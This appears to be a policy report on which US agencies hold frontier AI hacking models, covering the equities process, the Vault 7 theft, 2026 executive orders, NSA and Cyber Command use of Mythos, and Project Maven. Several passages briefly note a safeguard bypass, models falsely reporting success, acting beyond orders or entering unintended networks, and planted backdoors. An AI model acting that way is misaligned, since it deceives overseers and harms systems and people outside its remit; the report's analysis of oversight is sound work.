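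The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure of newly discovered flaws the default, "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using them. Under this charter, an agency submits a flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, which tells the other agencies. Those with an interest in the flaw say whether they want to disclose or restrict it, and a board with members from across the government discusses the cases where they disagree. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and how valuable it is for intelligence or operations. It can also choose a middle option, such as telling users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

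The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The figure is only partly reassuring because one flaw like EternalBlue can matter more than hundreds of minor ones, and because it excludes how long the agency used a flaw before reporting it.

The larger weakness is that the process covers flaws and leaves the security of tools to the agencies that hold them. When the board decides to keep a flaw, it relies on the agency to keep it secret. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the government published the charter after losing control of tools that attackers then used at home and abroad, but a board can follow the charter perfectly and the secret can still get out. AI models would make keeping flaws riskier, because a rival with a similar model may soon find the same ones. The board also discusses disputed cases one at a time,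 so it would struggle with a model that produced hundreds.

### Vault 7

The best account of how a guarded unit loses its tools comes from the CIA, an intelligence agency outside the Defense Department. In March 2017 WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents, began releasing material about the agency's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The leak made the CIA shut down some operations, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*. The agency's internal review was later used as evidence in court, and Senator Ron Wyden obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft.

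The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that in the spring of 2016 an employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data from a network where the Center for Cyber Intelligence developed its tools. The range is so wide because the network did not monitor its users and kept poor records of activity on its servers. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it.

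Once inside the network, users could reach far more than they needed. They shared administrator passwords, so even a good log might not have shown who had used an account. The centre did not separate most of its sensitive tools from one another, old material stayed available indefinitely, and nothing effective stopped people from copying files to removable drives. The investigators thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder with the final versions of the tools, partly because it was better protected and partly because several terabytes are hard to smuggle out. The weights of a large AI model can also be bulky, which might slow a thief in the same way.

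The unit kept the most closely guarded tools in the building on a network that was less protected than the one used for routine office work. The unit's network was officially accredited and met every agency requirement at the time, but those requirements were weaker for "mission systems", the networks that individual units ran for their own operations, than for the CIA's ordinary office computers. Units had argued for years that they needed this freedom to work quickly. No single officer had the power to keep every system secure while it was in use, so nobody was accountable when one was insecure.

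According to the review, this happened because the centre, under pressure to meet operational needs, had built weapons at the expense of protecting its own systems. Its daily security habits had become "woefully lax", and it had not prepared a response in case its tools leaked. The agency had also missed warning signs about people with access, partly because its security, medical and personnel offices did not combine what they knew. Its extra checks on users with high-level computer access covered those on the office network but not those on mission systems, including the developers.

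The investigators wanted tighter divisions within the unit, so that staff could reach only the tools and exploits they needed. They did not recommend sharing the tools more widely. That seems right, because opening the same poorly secured network to general use would have given more people the chance to steal from it. But the loss does undermine the assumption that a small, vetted and secretive workforce makes up for missing network controls. Trust among colleagues may even have made those controls seem unnecessary, since the review describes a culture that put creativity and collaboration ahead of security.

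It is hard to know how often offensive cyber tools are stolen, because the public record consists mostly of thefts that someone chose to announce. WikiLeaks and the Shadow Brokers both wanted publicity. The CIA's investigators admitted that if a foreign state had received the agency's stolen data and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

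## Who decides where these systems go in the United States?

President Trump signed three documents on AI and computer security in June 2026, and none of them names an official who decides which part of the government gets a dangerous model. They cover who tests a model, who protects the computers it runs on, and how fast agencies should buy. Department heads usually choose between the NSA, Cyber Command and a shared platform, and the White House steps in when it wants to. A classified annex to one of the documents may contain more.

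### Testing a new model

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a *covered frontier model*.

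The NSA's director makes the "determination" after consulting other officials, but the order is unclear about what that word covers. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean the decision on each model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* takes it to mean the threshold. On either reading, an intelligence agency makes the final decision. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, contrasts this with giving the job to a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

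Hickok accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. She objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives Congress's audit office no role.

Companies can voluntarily give the government early access to covered models under a framework that the same agencies had to design within the same 60 days. A company can ask whether a model in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and it can help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and an early unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware. The final order says it authorises no compulsory licensing.

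Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted a White House official saying the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. The official's quoted statement does not mention the benchmark, so it is less clear whether that was ready too. Companies discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August and agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House had still not published the text in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

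Axios learned some of the framework's contents from unnamed sources. A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the models stay in high-security storage with limited access, and detailed logs record who uses them. Several officials take part in the review, although the order leaves the determination to one of them.

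The framework excludes open models. The government therefore has no agreed preview of the models whose weights it could never recall.

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies to find software flaws and coordinate fixes. The order does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so it is unclear whether the flaws the clearinghouse finds go through that process or straight to the software's makers.

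### Two memoranda on national security

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It has four pillars:

- *Adoption* means making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay".
- *Adaptation* means using commercial or open-source products where possible, customising or building systems where necessary, and sharing the results across agencies.
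- *Assurance* covers testing, security and control, including a rule that no supplier may be able to disable a system the military depends on.
- *Accountability* makes commanders and agency heads answer for lawful use.

The passage on adoption is the closest the three documents come to a general rule on placement, and it favours general use. It makes no exception for covered frontier models, a term that does not appear in the memorandum. A Secretary of Defense could cite this passage to put a hacking model on a department-wide platform, or cite the passage on assurance, which calls for rigorous security measures, to confine the model to the NSA. The memorandum also orders the agencies to start exchanging data and models across their separate secure networks, which will make it hard to keep track of every copy.

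Agency heads also have some power over which companies' models stay in use. They must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. But they can grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, so a secretary could keep using an especially useful model from such a company. They must inform the President's science and national security advisers within 30 days of granting a waiver.

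A week later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). It covers *national security systems*, broadly the government computers used for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. The NSA's director is their National Manager. If a system faces a serious threat, he can use an emergency directive to order the agency that owns it to take any lawful action to protect it, even if a contractor runs it. For an AI model with a dangerous weakness, that could presumably mean disconnecting it.

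A committee chaired by a National Security Council official sets the standing security rules. Its members represent the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office and the NSA. The committee also decides which of the NSA director's existing standing directives to adopt as its own, and he must then withdraw his versions. He therefore loses some routine power over other agencies' systems but keeps his emergency powers.

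Memorandum 12 also has a large exception. Measures taken under it may not impede military or intelligence activities, and it gives nobody authority to interfere with the methods of intelligence collection or covert action. An intelligence unit with a hacking model could cite this exception to ask for the kind of looser security that CIA units sought before the Vault 7 theft.

General Rudd heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the two organisations with the most obvious use for a hacking model. He also decides what counts as covered and can act in an emergency. But none of the three documents authorises him to assign a model to an agency he does not run.

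These are the deadlines that matter most for placement, counted from the day Trump signed each document:

| Due in 2026 | Document | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Order 14409 | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | Form the clearinghouse for software flaws |
| 1 August | Order 14409 | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Build the benchmark and design the voluntary framework |
| 3 September | Memorandum 11 | Secretary of Defense | Revise the directive on autonomous weapons |
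| 3 September | Memorandum 11 | Security committee and budget office | Write a policy on AI in national security systems |
| 3 September | Memorandum 11 | Not specified | Issue the classified annex |
| 10 September | Memorandum 12 | Security committee | Decide which of the NSA director's standing directives to keep |
| 3 October | Memorandum 11 | Secretary of Defense, Director of National Intelligence and heads of agencies with intelligence units | Change purchasing rules so that new models arrive quickly from several suppliers |
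| 3 October | Memorandum 11 | Secretary of Defense (through the NSA) and Director of National Intelligence | Submit standard methods for testing AI systems |

### What happened to the 2024 limits

Memorandum 11 cancelled National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in 2024. A framework published with Biden's memorandum banned some uses of AI, marked others as high-impact, and set minimum safeguards, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group.

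One ban was on removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The high-impact list included malicious software that an AI system writes or rewrites without human oversight, which is close to what a hacking agent might do. Any unit planning to use a model this way, guarded or ordinary, had to complete extra checks first, but the list did not determine who held the model.

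The new memorandum forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, but its public text has no list of high-impact uses. Such a list may return, because the policy on national security systems must follow the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate", and those rules have their own high-impact category.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* calls Biden's memorandum outdated and says it burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers. The new memorandum adds that rivals are already using military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties, and that national security staff should not have worse models than the public. To prevent abuse, the administration relies on the chain of command, in which each commander answers to a superior and finally to an elected president. Outside the administration, Rocco's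 *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed the updated military policies and the effort to recruit technical staff.

EPIC mainly objects that the memorandum tells agencies to respect rights without explaining how, and that most of its contents discourage them from doing so. EPIC also objects to the phrase "American citizens" in the privacy passages, because constitutional protections cover noncitizens in the United States too.

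The administration has a point about ordinary tools, since a logistics officer gains nothing from using an older model than the one on his phone. The argument is weaker for hacking, because the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, so a soldier without a model that accepts them is no worse off than a civilian. EPIC is mainly worried about surveillance, but its complaint about missing procedures applies to hacking models too. Without a common procedure, each agency head has to decide how much checking is enough and may be under pressure to adopt the model quickly.

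### Following one model through the process

Suppose an American company has almost finished a closed model that can write exploits for unknown flaws. The company asks the government to assess it. The agencies run the classified benchmark, the NSA's director designates the model a covered frontier model, and the government gets access for up to 30 days while it and the company choose other partners.

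The public process ends there, before anyone has assigned the model to an agency. The NSA might buy access for its hackers while the CIA signs a separate contract. The Secretary of Defense might put the model on a classified network that many commands use. By May 2026, the department had agreements with eight AI companies for such networks. None of the three documents requires one official to choose between these plans. The Secretary can choose within the Defense Department, but if the department and the CIA both want the model, they can both buy it unless the White House objects.

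Actual releases have been less orderly. OpenAI planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 in June, before the framework existed. Instead, on 26 June it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress recounts the episode in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

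Anthropic had less say on 12 June, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but according to the Center for American Progress, everyone lost access in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and says that it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Apparently, the government acted after Amazon reported a way around the model's safeguards. Some NSA users also lost access to Mythos 5 that month, after the White House imposed limits.

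The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only, though it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that a compulsory licensing scheme would need a basis in statute, and that the order cites none. Both can be right, because the government has no general power to license models, but a company that has watched a rival lose its customers overnight will probably agree to a request. This bargaining also affects where models are placed, because an agency that rents a model can lose it if the maker and the White House fall out.

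### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to advise him on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, a former financial regulator who became Director of National Intelligence in August. In that post, he is already one of the two officials General Rudd answers to. The vice-chairs are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Defense Department's central AI office. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

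The Force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. Its charter, which the Wall Street Journal obtained, calls for ways to strengthen the government's response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. The charter also suggests considering whether companies should be legally required to report break-ins and attempts to get around their safeguards, the Hindustan Times reported. The White House can extend the Force's work or transfer it to an agency.

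As described so far, the Force can recommend where dangerous models should go but cannot assign them. Its members could do more in their own posts. Hegseth can move a model within his department, and Michael already supervises the office that runs the department's shared AI tools. Clayton has mostly emphasized speed, telling the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

The Force's early work has concerned the companies' own controls. On 3 December its members met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to aim to have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January 2027. Before a military buys a model, those checks might catch that it enters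 systems in unexpected ways, but they do not cover what a command does with the model afterwards.

### What Congress has decided

Congress has written more rules about who commands cyber forces than about who holds AI models. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 began to address this by requiring the Defense Department to create a steering committee on AI systems more advanced than today's, and a cross-functional team to develop a common way of assessing the models the department uses. Both bodies are inside the department and work mainly on policy and assessment, so the Secretary can still choose which command gets a model.

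Outside the defence bills, several senators have asked the administration for details of the voluntary framework, and members of Congress have introduced two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. According to the Hindustan Times, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the Super Intelligence Force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

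These proposals mostly concern whether a company may release a model. A law on release would not settle which agency should hold the model, but Congress could decide that separately. For example, before a hacking model leaves a guarded unit for general use, Congress could require a certification like the one it requires for splitting Cyber Command from the NSA.

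## Which military bodies hold the strongest hacking models?

The NSA has the best-documented access to the strongest hacking models of any American military body. Unnamed officials have described its use of Anthropic's Mythos models since April 2026. Cyber Command is building its own AI programme, and its leaders have said more about the programme than about its models.

Officials who speak on the record mostly describe plans, budgets and safeguards. Accounts of what Mythos does inside the NSA come almost entirely from anonymous sources. The accounts first described tests of American networks and, by the summer, work on foreign ones.

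### April and May

Axios first reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and one of its two sources said other parts of the Defense Department were using it too. Axios could not establish what the NSA was using the model for, but defensive work seemed most likely, because most other organisations that had it were searching their own systems for flaws. The NSA already differed from those organisations, because the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use.

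Two conflicting accounts from June support the defensive reading, because both have Mythos attacking the government's own systems. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said General Rudd had told him that the model needed only hours to get into nearly all of the government's classified systems. The Economist repeated the remark, but its defence editor then posted that an American official had told him Warner had misunderstood, according to DiMolfetta. The official said *red teams* had used the model on internal networks. A red team attacks its own side's systems with permission, so that defenders can fix what it finds. Neither account includes how many networks the teams attacked or what access they started with, so the remark is weak evidence of how Mythos would do against a foreign network.

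In the first half of May, Rudd announced a task force from both of his organisations. Politico learned of it from an internal email and unnamed sources, and The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* summarises Politico's report. The task force is to work out how to run commercial AI models safely on "high-side" systems, the networks with the highest classification. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise.

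The NSA set up that centre in 2023 to help the government and its contractors protect AI systems from theft and tampering. In a 2024 memorandum, since cancelled, President Biden also told the NSA to use the centre to develop classified tests of how much a model could help an attacker, so it was an obvious place to look for people who could judge Mythos. Putting Cyber Command in charge is harder to justify on safety grounds, because an officer from a command that wants the models now runs the study of how to use them safely.

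It is not entirely clear from the reports whether the task force also covers offensive operations. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Plans to Adopt and Weaponize Latest Cyber-Capable AI Models*, Politico described its remit as using leading models "in all aspects" of the Pentagon's missions. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Politico that AI tools were becoming essential for both defensive and offensive operations. Because he had left the command, his comment is better evidence of what insiders expect than of the task force's orders.

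Later in May, the White House had to decide whether the NSA could keep using Mythos. Unnamed officials said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the agency to continue, according to a New York Times report reprinted as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). This was partly because the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which were scarce in the closed data centres that serve classified networks, while Mythos could also run on the previous generation of chips. In addition, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA. Agencies that wanted a leading model on a classified network that spring therefore had few options.

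### June to September

In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA had Anthropic engineers on site, but summaries of the story differ on whether the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations. The Decoder wrote that it was, and that it could use the model to break into networks in China or Iran. Small Wars Journal wrote in *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) that any use in offensive missions remained unconfirmed. The more cautious account is safer to rely on because the Financial Times story used anonymous sources.

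About two weeks later, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5 because of the government's export controls on Anthropic's newest models. One of DiMolfetta's sources thought the agency could still use earlier versions under existing arrangements. The official who corrected Warner's remark said the red teams had lost Mythos because their permission came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected organisations. Both accounts may be right if different parts of the agency had the model on different terms. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

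In August, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), another reprint from the New York Times, cited officials who said the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the military's network defences and looking for possible weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Current and former officials also described tests of whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left said shutting Mythos down would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

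Looking for a weakness in a foreign network is a step towards breaking in, but it may only involve studying the software the target uses. The August account therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the June headlines. Officials say the NSA is exploring Mythos for use in attacks, but nobody has publicly identified an operation in which the agency used the model to break into a foreign network.

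The clearest statement on the record came on 27 August, when Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an industry event: "We want access to all the models". He did not say which ones the agency already used, or whether any company had given it an unreleased one. As DiMolfetta points out, "access" could mean at least three things:

- using a model through a service that the company controls;
- running a copy inside a government environment;
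- receiving a model in order to test the security of classified networks.

In the first case, the company keeps custody of the weights and the NSA has only operating access. In the second, the agency may also have custody, depending on who controls the environment and the files. The June cut-off doesn't show which case applied to Mythos, because an agency that obeys the White House would stop using the model when told to, even if it had a copy on its own machines.

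In September David Imbordino, head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, described a different use. The agency was looking at how AI could help analysts sort through the huge volume of data it collects and spot anomalies, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). This work needs a model that reads quickly, and a model with no hacking skill might do it well.

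### Why the NSA came first

The administration's reasons can only be inferred from scattered remarks and from what the NSA already had, namely staff with clearances and networks closed to the public internet. An agency without such networks would have to test a hacking model on commercial servers, where a mistake could expose classified material or let the model reach outside systems.

The NSA also had legal grounds to attack the government's most sensitive systems in tests, because it oversees their security, and to study other states' networks, because it collects foreign intelligence. A civilian agency would have grounds to test only its own systems and none to study foreign networks.

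Limits on the NSA's powers also helped. The law largely bars the agency from collecting intelligence inside the United States. It could therefore accept a contract that ruled out using the model on Americans' data, the kind of condition the Pentagon had refused, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

Perhaps the best argument for the NSA holding these models is its staff's skill. A model that scans a large network may report hundreds of possible flaws, and somebody has to work out which are real, which are dangerous and what to do about them. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Washington Technology, 2026) quotes one person who made this point about civilian agencies, saying that access alone was no "magical silver bullet". The NSA employs people whose job is to find and use such flaws. They are also more likely to notice when a model falsely reports success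 or does something nobody asked for.

Early access also had political support. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have it, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). But he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role in AI policy.

### One agency as tester, defender and attacker

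The NSA's director helps decide which models count as dangerous under the June executive order, while his agency defends military networks and breaks into foreign ones. Mythos brings the agency's defensive and offensive work closer together. Suppose that while testing a Pentagon network, the model finds an unknown flaw in a commercial program that Chinese ministries also use. The agency's defenders would want the program's maker to fix the flaw, and its hackers would want to keep it secret. The disclosure process that is supposed to settle such disputes has its secretariat at the NSA.

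The conflict over testing is less obvious. An agency that wants all the models has a reason to bring as many as possible into the government's early-access scheme, and the director helps decide which ones qualify. A decent reply is that the people who attack networks are the best judges of whether a model can do so. An outside body could still check their results if it had staff with security clearances and the same access.

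The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do that job, and it was reportedly testing Mythos by April. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter that praised the centre's experts as a trusted resource for American AI companies and cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House was reining the centre in as national security concerns grew. The report was dated a week after the executive order. If that report is right, the civilian centre was losing influence while the NSA took on more of the work.

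The NSA shares some of what it learns. On 22 June it joined its British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts in a public warning about AI and cyber risk. On 8 September it issued an advisory with the FBI and CISA accusing Chinese companies of copying American models through *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers (listed in the NSA's *News & Highlights*, 2026). Defenders can learn from such notices what to worry about, but the notices don't give anyone a model for finding flaws.

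### How long the civilian defender waited

The NSA had access to Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but two sources told Axios that CISA did not have access. By then CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and the President had proposed cutting up to $707 million from its next budget. Its acting director joined early White House calls about the new models but had little influence on the response, according to a source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

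Other civilian agencies were also waiting for access to Mythos. Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026) reported that the White House budget office was looking into safeguards for a possible modified version of the model in April, but an official said the office was "not giving access to anything to agencies". In June five unnamed people told Washington Technology that the officials who run agencies' computer systems were frustrated. One said that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, had imposed a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic while private companies used the model freely. Anthropic had briefed the officials itself in May because nobody in the government had. Another person said that the office had lobbied for wider access in some cases, and that some agencies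 wanted the model much more than others. These complaints come from one side of the dispute, and the office did not reply to them.

In June, officials discussed making CISA the hub for Mythos scans across the government, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). The agency got full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, though still without clear guidance from the White House, as DiMolfetta reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). About seven weeks earlier, Axios had reported that CISA had no access. By July, CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was running Mythos on federal code to find flaws before foreign spies and criminals did, according to three Reuters sources quoted in Paganini's *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (2026).

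Seven weeks is a long delay if an attacker has a similar model, but harmless otherwise. None of these reports claims that the NSA kept the model from CISA, so it would be unfair to blame the agency for the whole delay. Anthropic's short list of recipients, the White House's caution and the cuts at CISA all seem to have contributed. The delay does show that the NSA's access did not automatically extend to the civilian agencies that had the same kind of flaws to find, and that somebody had to negotiate their access separately.

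### Cyber Command's programme

Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's first chief AI officer, gave the fullest public account of its plans in April, in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The command had money set aside for AI for the first time that year and was spending it on trials of commercial tools and on infrastructure that lets operators switch between models. Novotny wanted operators to be able to run any developer's model, including an open-source one from China, with "no politics" involved.

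In June, the NSA quickly lost access to a model because of a dispute elsewhere. Swappable models reduce this risk, because a command can replace one within days. Open models reduce it further, because the command can keep the weights and nobody can withdraw them.

But each swap also changes what the operators can do. A new model may be better at hacking than the old one, or worse at staying within its orders, and tests of the old one won't reveal this. The government's voluntary testing framework leaves out open models, so the command could not rely on it to check a Chinese open model. It would have to look for hidden weaknesses itself, including any the maker had planted. Novotny's plan therefore depends on testing models as quickly as the command swaps them. The AI Security Center could perhaps do this, since it already supplies the joint task force with experts.

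Novotny said that the command was testing different levels of human supervision and had ruled out letting a tool run with no human involved. He did not describe the levels. At one end, a person might approve each instruction before the model sends it to a target. At the other, a person might set a goal, watch the model work and stop it if something looked wrong. The second is much faster, but it relies on the supervisor understanding what the model is doing in time to intervene. Both could fairly count as keeping a human involved, so the command could use either without contradicting Novotny's statement.

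He expected existing military rules to protect civilians. He said operators who train a model to attack a whole country's networks would know beforehand about the hospitals and schools, and would check that the model did what they intended. This expectation is reasonable for targets someone has listed, but harder to apply to a shared server that turns out to also serve a hospital. A model working quickly might reach such a server before its operators knew it existed.

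Novotny also told a conference panel that the point of a military is partly "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous". He was talking about accepting risk on missions. But the CIA's investigators blamed the Vault 7 theft on a unit that had put making weapons ahead of protecting its own systems, and a command that holds a hacking model will be tempted to do the same.

Rudd gave Congress the official account on 28 April in his *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), which says Cyber Command uses AI for "collection, detection, exploitation, maneuver, and command and control". Exploitation here means making use of access to a network, so the list includes intrusion as well as defence. Rudd said that many of the command's AI pilot projects were already affecting operations, and that a five-year plan guided some of the work. The statement indicates that the command uses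 AI in intrusions, but it names no models and doesn't show whether the AI is nearly as capable as Mythos.

Much of this work involves an AI task force in the Cyber National Mission Force, the part of Cyber Command that confronts foreign hackers who threaten the United States. This task force is separate from the joint task force that Rudd announced in May. In 2025, the Cyber National Mission Force's teams traveled on more than two dozen missions to look for intruders on partner countries' networks. They could use a model there only on equipment outside American bases or over a connection back to one, and either would be harder to guard than a terminal at headquarters.

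### A guarded unit, or the start of wider use?

The NSA still seems to guard access to Mythos closely. Officials call its use experimental, the agency's staff have security clearances, and at least some users had permission only through a special programme. During the same months, officials elsewhere in the Defense Department were removing Anthropic's models. Nobody has reported that ordinary military staff can ask Mythos to write an exploit.

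The group with access is growing, though. It includes red teams and analysts at the NSA, and now CISA's code scanners. The joint task force could add Cyber Command's operators, and then the four headquarters that the services run to provide cyber support to the other combatant commands. Each of these groups has a good claim to access. Eventually, most of the government's cyber workforce could have access without anyone having decided to put the model into general use.

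Imbordino's plans for sorting data could also widen access. If the NSA buys one model for everything, analysts who only want help reading intercepts may get operating access to a system that can also hack. The agency could avoid this by giving them a version with its safeguards on, or a weaker model. Kosiba said that humans would "double-, triple-check" the models' output for compliance with surveillance law. That check would catch an analyst's unlawful search more readily than a model's entry into the wrong network. It also gets harder as the volume of output grows, and the agency uses AI in order to handle more volume.

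A hardware shortage also limits access for now. In May the classified networks lacked the chips to run several of the newest models. The White House has approved a $9 billion request to fix the shortage, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that it was still waiting for Congress. In the meantime, the White House moved $800 million to get some computing capacity sooner. Once the new data centres open, the shortage will no longer limit access, so the NSA and Cyber Command will have to restrict it by rule.

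## How does AI pass from specialist offices into general military use?

Nobody has reported that the American military has given a hacking model to its ordinary staff, but it has given them other kinds of AI. Project Maven, which helps to find targets for weapons, began with a small Pentagon team in 2017 and had reached every combatant command by March 2026. GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's platform for commercial chatbots, opened to the whole workforce at once in December 2025. Maven got secure funding only after it had won users, whereas staff were ordered to use the chatbots from the start.

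### Project Maven's early years

In April 2017 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, started Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, so the team wanted software that could spot and label objects and people. The under secretary for intelligence oversaw the project. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and that Palantir, an American data company, replaced it.

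In 2022 the Biden administration divided Project Maven between two offices. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, took over the models that recognise objects. The department's central AI office paid for Palantir's software and managed the tools that handle text. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reported that autumn that Congress was delaying the change.

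Palantir's Maven Smart System puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one map. An AI model draws a yellow box around a possible target, and a user checks it. The software then compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can choose one, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

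The first contract for Maven, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million and covered five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion. By then the system had more than 20,000 users. CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimates that it had about 80,000 in 2026, but that estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every combatant command was using the system.

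Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer now at Georgetown University, said in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that Maven had succeeded because it had "very little structure". But she said the lack of structure had also left it with no formal training and too little computing power. Commands were using the software to find targets before the services had organised proper courses on it.

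### A budget line and a new owner

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System a *programme of record* by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. Once a system has that status, the services also know to start arranging training and maintenance, Probasco said. NGA's part of Maven had already become a programme of record in 2023, according to Palantir.

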